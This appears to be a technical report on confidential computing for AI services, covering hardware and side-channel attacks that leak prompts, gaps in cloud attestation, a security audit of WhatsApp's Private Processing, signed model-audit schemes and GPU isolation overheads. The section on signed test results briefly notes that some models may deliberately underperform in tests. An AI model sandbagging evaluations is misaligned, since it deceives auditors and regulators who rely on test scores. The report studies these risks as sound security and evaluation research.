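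The researchers first spent about six hours sending their own prompts to find where the table's entries were. After this preparation, they needed to observe each victim's prompt only once. The locations they found stay valid until the program restarts.

They tested the attack on 500 one-sentence questions and scored each result by

similarity = 1 − *d*(*P*, *P*′) / max(|*P*|, |*P*′|)

where *P* is the original prompt, *P*′ the recovered one, *d* the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, and |*P*| the length of *P*. A 50-character question recovered with four wrong letters would score 92%. They also tried 500 invented personal profiles and counted the details that they recovered exactly.

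| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Full credit card details, profiles | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| US Social Security number, profiles | 90.8% | 99.8% |

Even under observation, the tokenizer took only 62 milliseconds on average to process a question to Llama 3.2, so a user would hardly notice the delay. A GPU in confidential mode does not protect the tokenizer, which normally runs on the CPU. At the hospital, a doctor's description of a patient could therefore leak before it reaches the protected GPU.

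The tests gave the attacker easier conditions than a real service would. The victim was a single program, built on the open-source library llama.cpp, running in a virtual machine with one processor core. A busy service that handles many users' prompts at once on several cores would probably produce a noisier signal. The measured accuracy also applies only when the preparation has succeeded.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) replies that software inside the TEE can prevent such attacks if developers follow Intel's guidance on side channels. The researchers agree that this is possible and built a lookup table whose memory accesses reveal nothing about the token. Each lookup took 52 to 369 times as long as in an ordinary table, but that was still only microseconds, much less than the model needs for a short prompt.

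Intel's reply leaves the customer or its software supplier to fix the leak, and only in the program already shown to leak. Other parts of an AI service may also access memory in patterns that depend on secret data. Hornetz and colleagues informed Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. A customer of a private AI service should ask whether the provider has changed its tokenizer since then.

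Independent reviews have not established whether isolation withstands the operator either. Google's *Intel TDX 1.5 Full Report* explicitly excluded attacks that leak memory access patterns. Intel has tried to make these patterns harder to observe by blocking single-stepping, in which the host pauses a protected machine after every instruction. *TDXploit* restored single-stepping after Intel's patch, with more than 99.99% accuracy, which was higher than without the defence. Hornetz and colleagues report that Intel plans to fix this too, and that the attack is slow enough for a program to detect.

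### Which attacks still work

| Attack | Access needed | Hardware affected | What the attacker gains | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Memory module once, or only software if the module is unlocked | AMD EPYC, third and fourth generation | Broken attestation | Fixed in firmware, and the report shows it |
| WireTap | Memory connection, plus the host's software | Intel SGX on DDR4 servers | SGX attestation keys | No fix |
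| Battering RAM | Memory connection, plus the host's software | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR4 servers | Access to protected memory | No fix |
| TEE.fail | Memory connection, plus the host's software | Intel and AMD on DDR5 servers, including Xeon 6 and Zen 5 | Intel attestation keys, and application keys on AMD | No fix |
| MilanLaunchy with BadFuse | Software only | AMD EPYC Milan | Root seed and forged reports | AMD considers no action necessary |
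| StackWarp | Software only | AMD SEV-SNP, up to Zen 5 | Control inside the virtual machine | Fixed in microcode, and most reports show it |
| TDXRay | Software only | Intel TDX, three Xeon generations up to Xeon 6 | Prompts and other secrets | Open in hardware, but applications can protect themselves |

TEE.fail and TDXRay matter most to customers renting new servers, because both work on recent chips and neither has been fixed in hardware. Milan is two generations older than AMD's Zen 5 servers, so customers can avoid it by choosing a newer machine.

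### The defenders' reply

Chip makers and their supporters answer that the chip makers never promised protection against these physical attacks. Wombatech reports that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude physical attacks from what their TEEs should withstand, and Intel and AMD both cite documents from 2021 or earlier. Asad and colleagues argue that TEE.fail and similar results "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical attacks. They say whoever houses the hardware should defend against them. Data centres have locks, cameras and access logs, and a technician who attaches a device to a running server risks being caught.

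Isolation also makes attacks harder, because an administrator who could otherwise copy a virtual machine's memory remotely must, on a patched machine, also have physical access or a software flaw that the manufacturer has not yet fixed.

However, the equipment is now so cheap that its price no longer stops anyone, which weakens the cost argument. The defence therefore depends almost entirely on who can enter the building.

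The exclusion of physical attacks is also not absolute. AMD fixed BadRAM, and in December 2025 it released protections against another physical attack, on its security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes these protections as defence in depth against an attack outside the threat model. Manufacturers evidently can deal with some physical attacks when a firmware update is enough, but they decline when the remedy would be a different memory design.

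Guards and locks do not stop TDXRay or the Milan attack, which an operator can carry out remotely. The chip makers also exclude much of this kind of attack from their threat models. Hornetz and colleagues note that Intel's model excludes side channels in the processor, and that AMD's excludes a hypervisor that monitors which memory pages a protected machine uses.

The reply is weakest if the operator is the adversary, because the guards work for the operator, which also decides who enters the building, keeps the access logs and can send a technician to any server. KU Leuven names data centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as realistic routes for Battering RAM.

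Some services don't run in a guarded building. Chuang and colleagues note that many blockchain projects let anyone join with their own machine if it passes attestation, so that users need not trust the operators. One project they broke was BuilderNet, which handles Ethereum transactions worth millions of dollars each month. They showed that a dishonest operator could see users' transactions in advance and profit from them without being detected. A company that rents GPUs from an unfamiliar supplier because they are cheap is in a similar position.

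All these results come from researchers' demonstrations, not from crimes by real cloud providers. A large provider's interest in its reputation is a good reason to trust it, but the chip does not supply that protection. Intel advises customers to understand the physical protection of the machines they rely on. For customers who fear the provider, this is close to ANSSI's advice to choose one they trust, and it contradicts the vendors' claim that isolation makes such trust unnecessary.

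## What attestation proves to an auditor or regulator

An attestation report can mislead an auditor even when nobody has attacked the chip. The chip signs a few values, such as a firmware version and the hash of some software. A regulator wants to know something much broader, such as whether a hospital processed its patients' data only with approved code. To answer that question from the signed values, the regulator needs other facts, most of which the chip cannot supply.

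### From a signed report to a compliance claim

Suppose the hospital's AI assistant runs in a confidential virtual machine on a public cloud, and the data protection authority asks for evidence that only approved code processed the records. The hospital has to establish six things, and the table shows what evidence each one needs and whether cloud customers could check it in 2025. The table draws on ANSSI and on *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a study of Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's services.

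| Link | Evidence | Could a cloud customer check it in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine chip | The report's signature and the certificates that lead back to the manufacturer | Yes |
| Patched firmware | The version numbers in the report, compared with a minimum that the customer sets | Yes, though mistakes are easy |
| Measured start-up | Hashes of the virtual machine's firmware, operating system and start-up settings | Only in part |
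| Measured application | Hashes of the AI program and the model | Only by trusting the provider's software |
| Reviewed source code | A review of the source, and proof that it produces the measured program | For the customer's own code, but rarely for the provider's |
| Controlled keys | The key broker's policy and its log of released keys | Yes, if the customer or an independent company runs the broker |

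The link to source code needs some explanation, because a hash tells an auditor nothing about what a program does. Someone has to read the source and then show, in simplified form, that

Hash(Build(source)) = *m*

where *m* is the measurement in the report and Build is the process that turns source code into a running program. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who repeats it gets exactly the same file. Without a reproducible build, the auditor may have reviewed one program while the chip measured another.

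To support the word "only" in its claim, the hospital needs evidence of which machines received the keys. An attestation report shows that one machine loaded approved software, but the same records could also have gone to a second machine that never produced a report. If the records leave the hospital encrypted, and the broker gives the key only to machines that pass attestation, an auditor can use the broker's log to rule this out. The evidence covers just the encrypted copy, not the one in the hospital's own record system, which its staff can read.

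A report also describes the software as it was loaded. ANSSI points out that the measurement doesn't cover memory pages the host can add after start-up. The usual remedy is a trusted boot chain, in which each program checks the next one before running it. The chip then needs to measure only the first program, but if any program runs the next one without checking it, the chain is broken and the report stays the same.

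An auditor may arrive a year later, when the virtual machine no longer exists, so the hospital should keep the original reports, the random numbers that show the reports were new at the time, the policy the broker applied, and the version of the source code that each hash corresponds to.

### Where the chain breaks in public clouds

ANSSI found in October 2025 that customers could not verify the complete boot chain of a confidential virtual machine on any cloud service. Checking that the chip is genuine and patched was generally well supported. Checking the code was much harder, for several reasons:

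- The provider supplies the first code that runs in the virtual machine. It often does not publish this code or let customers add a certificate for checking the next step.
- Customers cannot always sign the operating system's kernel with their own certificate.
- A virtual TPM, a software version of the component that records each step of start-up, usually holds the later measurements. Its code is not open to review either, and some providers run it outside the protected machine.
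- The checks usually stop once the kernel has started, before the customer's application runs.

A rogue administrator could use any of these gaps to insert code.

Eisoldt and colleagues examined five services in early 2025 and found that each had a different combination of gaps.

| Service | Start-up firmware | What runs after it |
|---|---|---|
| Azure virtual machine, AMD | Closed source, so customers cannot reproduce its hash | A virtual TPM inside the machine can measure it, but the TPM is also closed source |
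| Azure containers, AMD | Closed source | The report includes the customer's rules for its containers, but closed software enforces them |
| AWS virtual machine, AMD | Open source, with a hash that customers can reproduce | Not covered by the measurement, and an AWS tool modifies the system image before launch |
| Google virtual machine, AMD | Closed source, so customers can only compare its hash with Google's value | Not covered by the measurement |
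| Google virtual machine, Intel | Same | Covered, but Google's closed firmware takes the measurements |

On Azure's virtual machines, customers also could not request a report directly from the chip. Microsoft's software obtained one at start-up and stored it, so customers could not include a random number to prove that the report was recent. Microsoft offers a verification service that runs in an SGX enclave, but customers could check that service only against Microsoft's own reference value.

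Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that customers still had to trust the provider in every case and that, strictly speaking, this makes the services superfluous. Calling them superfluous goes too far for a hospital that worries about one dishonest technician, who may have no influence over the provider's firmware. But part of the evidence the hospital can give a regulator is the provider's assurance about its own software, which is the same kind of evidence as a contract or an audit certificate.

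A customer can avoid some of these gaps by renting a bare-metal machine and building its own boot chain. ANSSI says the techniques for this exist but require expert engineers. Some clouds also give customers full control of the code in an SGX enclave, though adapting an existing application to run in one is complex.

Microsoft was developing OpenHCL, an open-source version of the closed layer in its virtual machines, but had not yet deployed it when Eisoldt and colleagues did their study. In July 2026, engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA published a revised proposal for reporting CPU and GPU attestation results together on Azure, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Yeluri, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). A common format would make the results easier for an auditor to read. But the proposal is still an internet draft, and it standardises the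 verifier's conclusions, so the auditor would still have to trust the verifier.

Cyberus Technology's *Confidential Computing in 2026* ranks remote attestation among the hardest parts of confidential computing to implement correctly, especially across several clouds. It is a vendor's summary of its own report and draws on interviews with more than 40 professionals. A hospital can start by asking its provider whether it publishes the source code of the firmware and the virtual TPM, and whether a customer who builds that code gets a hash that matches the measured one.

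### What an outside review found at WhatsApp

Meta runs Private Processing, the system behind WhatsApp AI features such as message summaries, on its own machines with AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. It can therefore control every part of the system. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promises that nobody outside a conversation can read its messages, "not even Meta or WhatsApp".

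Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test that promise before launch. Six consultants with full access to the source code spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 problems, eight of high severity. The reviewers found no sign that Meta could read user data during processing or kept it afterwards. But several of the flaws would have let an attacker break the promise while users' phones still received valid attestation reports.

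One flaw was that the virtual machine loaded a configuration file after the chip had taken its measurement. The file could set environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. A dishonest Meta employee could have set the variable LD_PRELOAD to make the system load a malicious library, for example one that copied every message to another server. The measurement would have stayed the same because it didn't cover the file.

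Another flaw was that the measurement also did not cover the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies these tables. A hostile hypervisor could have described a fake device with access to protected memory, and the operating system would have granted that access.

Three more flaws were in the way the system checked attestation:

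- **Firmware version.** WhatsApp's app trusted the version number in the report without comparing it with AMD's certificate for the chip. Old firmware that an attacker had taken over could therefore have claimed to be new.
- **Freshness.** The report contained no random number from the user's phone. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an attacker who stole the keys of one session could have reused its report indefinitely on a fake server anywhere in the world.
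- **GPU.** The virtual machine did not verify the GPU's attestation report before using the GPU to run the language model.

Meta fixed all five. It now accepts only a fixed set of environment variables, includes a hash of the hardware tables in the measurement, and ties each report to one connection. In total, Meta resolved 16 of the 28 problems, partly resolved four, and left eight open. The eight open problems are all of low or informational severity.

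Two of the partly resolved problems were high-severity, and both concern what outsiders can verify. In the first, a valid report did not show that the chip belonged to Meta, so an attacker with a stolen attestation key could have posed as one of its servers. Meta now publishes a hash of each chip's certificate in a log that Cloudflare runs. An auditor can use the log to check whether a chip with a publicly known stolen key was in use, but not whether someone has tampered with the other chips.

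The other is that nobody outside Meta can rebuild the system from its source code. Meta registers every approved software image in a public log that allows additions but no deletions, and users' phones reject any image that isn't in the log. Researchers can therefore find out that an image exists and examine the finished program once Meta releases it, but examining a finished program is much slower than reading source code. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta publish source code wherever possible and commit to a maximum delay before it releases each image. Meta says it is working towards reproducible builds.

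Hess and colleagues warned that the tokenizer might leak messages through the processor's caches, but rated this open problem as only informational. Hornetz and colleagues later used such a leak to recover whole prompts from machines with Intel TDX. Their attack does not automatically work on Meta's AMD machines, but a regulator who reads an old review should check whether later research has changed the severity of its findings.

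The consultants did not test physical attacks or examine AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware, and they spent only five engineer-days checking the fixes. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the same system for Meta. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 vulnerabilities in the two reports combined, though some may be duplicates.

Trail of Bits attributes the flaws to Meta's implementation rather than to the idea of a TEE, and expects other companies to make the same mistakes. Meta would have found many of the flaws if it had tested what happens when a component misbehaves or sends malicious input. A hospital has fewer security engineers than Meta, so its regulator has good reason to ask for an independent review as well as the attestation reports.

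### Certificates and standards

Regulators can't commission a review like WhatsApp's for every hospital, and in other areas of security they often rely on product certificates. Under Common Criteria, a laboratory tests a product against a protection profile, an agreed list of threats and requirements for that type of product. ANSSI has certified several TEEs this way, but none of them could run a remote customer's code and attest to it. As of October 2025, no protection profile existed for that use.

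NIAP, which runs the US Common Criteria scheme, has since updated a broader profile, the *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026). A certificate under this profile covers only the functions that the laboratory evaluated, so a buyer should check whether those included remote attestation and protection from the host.

An international standard on confidential computing is also being drafted. DIN, the German standards body, lists the draft as *ISO/IEC DIS 25093-1* (2026), with a public comment deadline of 3 September 2026. The draft is the first part of a planned series and covers "overview and concepts". It should help regulators and vendors use the same terms, but a laboratory would need more detailed requirements to test a product.

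Vendors have made more progress with FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which has four levels. NIST's *Certificate #4941* covers the cryptographic coprocessor in AMD's "Genoa" server processors, and *Certificate #5085* covers the one in the newer "Turin" generation. Both are at Level 1, the lowest. NVIDIA's H100 has reached Level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement from Corsec, the consultancy that helped NVIDIA through the process.

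These certificates are useful when a rule or contract requires validated encryption, but they provide little evidence of isolation. AMD's two certificates cover the part of the chip that performs cryptographic calculations, and both list "non-invasive security", which concerns side channels, as not applicable. Researchers demonstrated both TEE.fail and StackWarp on Zen 5, the generation that includes Turin. Those attacks do not contradict Turin's certificate, because the validation did not test whether a virtual machine can withstand an attack by its host.

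More validations are in progress. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026) records that a module for NVIDIA's Vera, the CPU in the Vera Rubin rack, entered review in September 2026. NIST's *IUT List*, which shows modules still in laboratory testing, had no visible entry for Intel TDX or an NVIDIA GPU on 28 November 2026. Modules leave the list when the laboratory submits its results, so a missing entry does not mean that a product lacks validation.

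### Signed test results for AI models

Attestation can also provide evidence about a model's behaviour. Suppose a developer tells the hospital that its model scored well on a safety test. The hospital would want to know that the score is real and that it came from the model the hospital is using. An outside auditor could run the test, but the developer may not want to share the weights, and the auditor may not want to share the questions, because the developer could train the model on them.

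Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose to run the test inside a TEE that neither side can look into:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test's code and data.
2. Both sides check the attestation report of a TEE that runs a published software image. The developer then encrypts the model for that TEE, and the auditor does the same with the test.
3. The TEE decrypts both, takes their hashes and runs the test in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the model or the test cannot interfere with the process.
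4. The TEE publishes the result in a public log, with a signed statement that links it to the hashes.

In simplified form, the statement is

*A* = Sign(*m*, Hash(model), Hash(test code), Hash(test data), *R*)

where *m* is the measurement of the TEE's software and *R* is the result. If the developer changed a single weight afterwards, the model's hash would no longer match.

When the hospital later uses the model, a second TEE loads it only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with another signed statement linking it to the model, the model's test result and the prompt. Unlike ordinary attestation reports, these statements could serve as evidence if a patient complains about an answer.

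The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on CPUs only. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per weight to save memory, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model outside the enclave and the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct answers on a knowledge test |
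|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| NVIDIA L40S GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

With the same number of cores, the enclave reduced speed by about 10%. It cost 2.2 times as much as running on the CPU without an enclave, mainly because the researchers had to rent a machine twice as large, with half its cores outside the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but by their own prices this is the ratio for the CPU without an enclave, and the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

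For a test that runs once per model version, the wait matters more than the money. At these rates, a test of one million tokens would take more than six days and cost $58 in the enclave, compared with under 90 minutes and $1.20 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. NVIDIA's measurements of confidential mode suggest that it could be even lower, but the researchers did not test this on their prototype.

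Using Nitro also weakens the evidence, because Amazon both designs the enclave hardware and operates the cloud. Eisoldt and colleagues left Nitro Enclaves out of their study for this reason. The developer could repeat the test on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that a regulator can choose which result to trust. But the model and the questions would be exposed if the security of any one TEE failed.

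### Why a signed result can come from a poor test

The signed statement shows that a particular test produced a particular result on a particular model, but not that the test was good. The TEE would also sign the results of a test whose code gave every model full marks.

The prototype's own tests illustrate the problem. One of them measured how often the model gave toxic replies, and the rate in the enclave was 2.4%. With *n* prompts and a measured rate *p*, the standard error is

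√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

which is about 0.7 percentage points here. The true rate for similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. Only 1.78% of the prompts were jailbreak attempts, in which a user deliberately tries to get around a model's safeguards. That is about nine prompts out of 500, far too few to show how the model would cope with determined misuse.

The tested model may also differ from the one people use. Schnabl and colleagues let a developer test a compressed version and attest that this version came from the full model, and they treat the result as a valid approximation. In their experiment, however, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model. A regulator should insist on a test of the version the developer will deploy.

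Schnabl and colleagues note that some models may also deliberately underperform in tests. A TEE would record the misleading score accurately. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train the model on them, but it also prevents the public from judging their quality, because the log contains only their hash. The auditor and the regulator, who agree on the test before the TEE starts, have to make that judgement.

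A general test of toxicity or school knowledge would be of little use to the hospital, and a single average score could hide the differences between patient groups that it has to look for. The hospital could instead write a test from its own patients' records, with a separate score for each group. A TEE would let it run that test on the developer's model without showing the developer the records.

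## What isolation costs when models answer requests

Confidential mode barely slows a GPU's arithmetic. It slows a language model when the CPU and GPU exchange commands or data, and when GPUs exchange data with one another. The share of throughput a service loses depends on how often its software makes these exchanges, and published figures range from about 1% to more than half.

### How a GPU answers a request

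A language model answers in two phases. In prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token. In decode, it generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Engineers measure prefill by the time to first token, which is how long the user waits for the answer to begin, and decode by the time per token.

Decode uses a GPU inefficiently when it serves only one user. The GPU has to read the model's weights from memory for every token, and it could use the same weights for other users' answers in little extra time. Inference engines, the programs that run models for many users, therefore group requests into batches, and each decode step produces one token for every request in the batch. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines, and NVIDIA has its own, TensorRT-LLM.

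A single step can take hundreds of kernel launches. Instead of sending them one by one, an engine can record a sequence of launches as a CUDA graph and replay it with one command. Eager mode means running without graphs.

If a model does not fit on one GPU, the engine often uses tensor parallelism, which divides the calculations in each layer among several GPUs. The GPUs have to add up their partial results over NVLink, in an operation called an all-reduce, before continuing to the next layer.

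### Two sources of delay

Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads on one server with eight B200 GPUs, first with isolation on and then off. They attribute the slowdown to encrypted NVLink traffic and to exchanges between the CPU and GPU, including kernel launches.

Isolation added about 12 microseconds to each kernel launch, raising the time from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. This delay does not depend on how long the GPU then works. When all eight GPUs belonged to one confidential group, the time per launch rose to about 31 microseconds. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found a similar pattern at Tinfoil. On the B300, a newer Blackwell GPU, launches took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4, and the delay also jumped when they moved from one GPU to several. They could not explain the jump, but observed that most of the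 added time went into setting up the encryption rather than the encryption itself.

NVLink lost 10% to 18% of its bandwidth in Asad and Grunseid's tests. They list a 10% loss for the all-reduce, but the two bandwidths printed beside it, 185 and 156 gigabytes per second, differ by 16%. Small messages slowed down more. A short write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

Asad and Grunseid attribute this delay to NVLink encryption, but Verma and Drean measured a similar delay on the H200, a Hopper GPU that does not encrypt NVLink. Isolation added 9 to 13 microseconds per exchange on the H200 and 10 to 15 on the B300, which suggests another cause. Verma and Drean suspect bookkeeping in NVIDIA's closed firmware. If they are right, faster encryption hardware would not remove the delay.

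Isolation adds almost no time to the calculation itself. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) recorded 96,000 matrix multiplications as one CUDA graph and ran it on a B300. The graph took 7.03 seconds without isolation and 7.04 with it. Isolation also uses little GPU memory, about 700 megabytes of the B200's 183 gigabytes in Asad and Grunseid's tests.

### A worked example

Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on one B200 with vLLM and a batch of eight requests.

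1. Without isolation, the GPU generated 1,772 tokens per second. Since each step produces eight tokens, a step took 8 / 1,772 seconds, or 4.51 milliseconds.
2. With isolation, throughput fell to 1,179 tokens per second, or 6.79 milliseconds per step.
3. Isolation therefore added 2.28 milliseconds to each step.
4. This version of vLLM split its CUDA graph at every attention layer (the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones), so the CPU still sent about 185 launches per step. At 12 microseconds each, they would add 2.2 milliseconds.

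The estimate is close to the measured delay. In general, if a step takes time *t* without isolation and needs *n* launches that each take *ℓ* longer with it, the throughput penalty is

*p* = *nℓ* / (*t* + *nℓ*)

In this example, the formula gives 33% extra time. If a larger batch lengthened the step to 15 milliseconds, the same 185 launches would add only 13%. Asad and Grunseid similarly project that the extra time would shrink towards 15% at the batch sizes of a busy service.

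The formula is less exact than the close match suggests. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, it predicts 2.2 extra milliseconds, but isolation added 3.7. Asad and Grunseid advise treating 12 microseconds per launch as a minimum. The same test provides stronger evidence that launches matter, because recording the whole step as one CUDA graph reduced the added time to 0.09 milliseconds.

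Yin and Wang explain the slowdown differently. They profiled Qwen3.6-27B on one B300, where isolation reduced throughput by 26%, and traced nearly all the lost time to 1,138 small copies from CPU to GPU. Each copy took an average of 1,389 microseconds with isolation and 32 without it. They rule out kernel launches as the cause because eager mode slowed the model equally with and without isolation.

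However, the attempted fixes cast some doubt on this explanation. Combining some of the copies saved only about one millisecond per step, and reusing the same memory for them did not help. Only a change to the engine's scheduling made a large difference, so the profiler may have counted some of the time the copies spent waiting for other work as time spent copying. Under either explanation, the CPU and GPU should communicate less often.

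### How inference engines avoid the delay

After each decode step, the CPU needs a copy of the tokens the GPU has produced. An engine normally requests this small copy and prepares the next step while the GPU is still working. In confidential mode, the copy goes through a bounce buffer, and the engine's main program must wait for it to finish. The GPU then sits idle until the engine sends it the next step.

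This wait can substantially reduce throughput. With Qwen3-8B on the standard version of SGLang, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 34% at 16 simultaneous requests and 39% at 64. They report that isolation does not increase power use, and the idle GPU drew 543 watts instead of 687. But throughput fell by more than power did, so by their figures the energy used per token rose by about 29%.

The remedy is to have a separate worker thread make the copy, so that it can wait while the main part of the program continues. NVIDIA has prepared such a change for SGLang. With this and related patches, Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of less than 1% on Qwen2.5-72B with up to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

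These figures are not a clean before-and-after comparison, because a 72-billion-parameter model keeps the GPU busy longer than an 8-billion-parameter one and would hide some of the delay anyway. In another single-GPU test, which gives more direct evidence, the worker thread cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without isolation.

Yin and Wang tried a simpler remedy, changing one setting to turn off vLLM's overlapping of steps. On a B300, this raised throughput with isolation from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. Without isolation, the same setting gave 4,153 tokens per second, so they conclude that isolation then reduces performance by only about 1%. But a customer who didn't need isolation would leave the overlap on and get 4,522 tokens per second, so throughput with isolation is still 9% lower than it would be for that customer.

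They also wrote a worker-thread patch for vLLM, which they say closes up to 92% of the gap. But they measured the patched engine at 92% of the throughput without isolation, which means the patch closed only about half of the gap. They did not repeat the test before their access to the B300 server ended.

Several other choices affect the penalty:

- **CUDA graphs.** In Verma and Drean's tests, running vLLM in eager mode added 25 to 35 percentage points to the increase in time per token.
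- **Pinned memory.** Programmers often lock data in place in CPU memory so that the GPU can fetch it directly. On the B300, isolation cut the speed of such transfers from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11. Ordinary memory, normally the slower option, still managed 15.
- **Speculative decoding.** This technique guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together. It normally saves time, but it needs extra exchanges between CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the penalty on one Blackwell GPU from between 21% and 26% to about 70%.

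NVIDIA's promise that code needs no changes therefore covers protection but not speed. NVIDIA's own benchmark used patched versions of SGLang and FlashInfer. Verma and Drean expect later NVIDIA drivers to include some of these fixes. Support for TDISP would remove the bounce buffers that make many of the fixes necessary.

### When several GPUs share a model

Better scheduling cannot remove the slowdown from NVLink, but engineers can reduce how much data the GPUs exchange. Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion of them for each token. They used 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, with 32 requests running at once. On eight B200s, isolation slowed the model by 2.8% in one set of repeated runs and 3.6% in another. On four, it slowed the model by 1.5%.

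Four GPUs also delivered 94% of the throughput of eight. For this model and load, an operator would save far more by using the right number of GPUs than by turning isolation off.

The loss on eight GPUs rose to 14.4% when Asad and Grunseid shortened the answers to 256 tokens. The GPUs exchange large blocks of data during prefill and have to wait for NVLink, but they exchange much less at each step of decode. A hospital assistant that reads a long patient file and returns a few likely diagnoses would be closer to this case than a chatbot that writes essays would.

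Isolation need not slow long prompts much if the GPUs divide the work differently. In a separate test with 256-token answers, MiniMax-M2.7 used tensor parallelism for its attention layers, and its penalty grew from 9.0% for prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5% for 32,000. Qwen3.5-397B had each GPU handle attention for its own requests, and its penalty fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. The division of work explains why the trends run in opposite directions, but it may not explain the whole difference because the models also differ.

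Verma and Drean measured much larger losses with Kimi K2.6 on standard vLLM. With a single request, throughput was 59% of normal on four B300s and 46% on eight. With 128 requests, it was 73% on four and 68% on eight. At low load, the GPUs have little to compute between exchanges, so the fixed delays take up more of each step.

### Why published penalties conflict

Early benchmarks on a single Hopper GPU showed small performance losses. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports losses below 9%, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports 4% to 8%. Later results for the same GPU generation showed larger losses. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, and *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026)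 reports 35% to 63%.

The table converts these and the Blackwell results to the share of throughput lost, as far as the published data allow.

| Source | Hardware | Model and software | Load | Reported result | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned | Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 32 requests at once, long answers | 1.5% to 3.6% less throughput | 1.5–3.6% |
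| Asad and Grunseid, untuned | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34% to 39% less throughput | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, patched SGLang | 4 to 256 requests at once | Up to 98% of normal performance | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Four models with 26 to 35 billion parameters, standard vLLM | Steady decoding, mostly for many users | 13% to 27% less throughput | 13.0–27.6% |
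| Verma and Drean | One to eight B300s | Several models, tuned and standard engines | 1 to 128 requests at once | About 1% to 118% more time per token | About 1–54% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, TensorRT-LLM | Batches of 1 to 64, short prompts and answers | 35% to 63% throughput overhead | Possibly 26–39% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral 7B and Qwen3-30B | 10 and 5 requests per second | Gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% | 15.0% and 17.5% |
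| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B, standard vLLM | Various batch sizes and prompt lengths | 4% to 8% less throughput | 4–8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 or H200 | Three models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, standard vLLM | One request at a time | Below 9% less throughput | 0–9% |

Part of the disagreement is arithmetic. If isolation increases the time per token by a fraction *L*, and nothing else changes, the throughput penalty is

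*p* = *L* / (1 + *L*)

A 100% increase in time per token halves throughput. Tinfoil's worst result, a 118% increase, corresponds to a 54% loss of throughput, which matches the 46% that Kimi K2.6 kept on eight GPUs.

Wang and colleagues measured throughput with and without isolation, but divided the difference by the lower figure, the one with isolation. For Mistral 7B, throughput fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, a loss of 15.0%, but they report a gap of 17.7%. Schambach and colleagues may have done the same. They report a throughput overhead of 35% to 63%, but the time per token rose by 35% to 74%, which would reduce throughput by only 26% to 43%.

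The measured overhead also depends on the baseline. Schambach and colleagues describe the overhead of their own system as negligible, but they were comparing it with a virtual machine and GPU that were already confidential. Their higher figures compare isolation with an ordinary virtual machine, which is the comparison a customer needs when deciding whether to turn isolation on.

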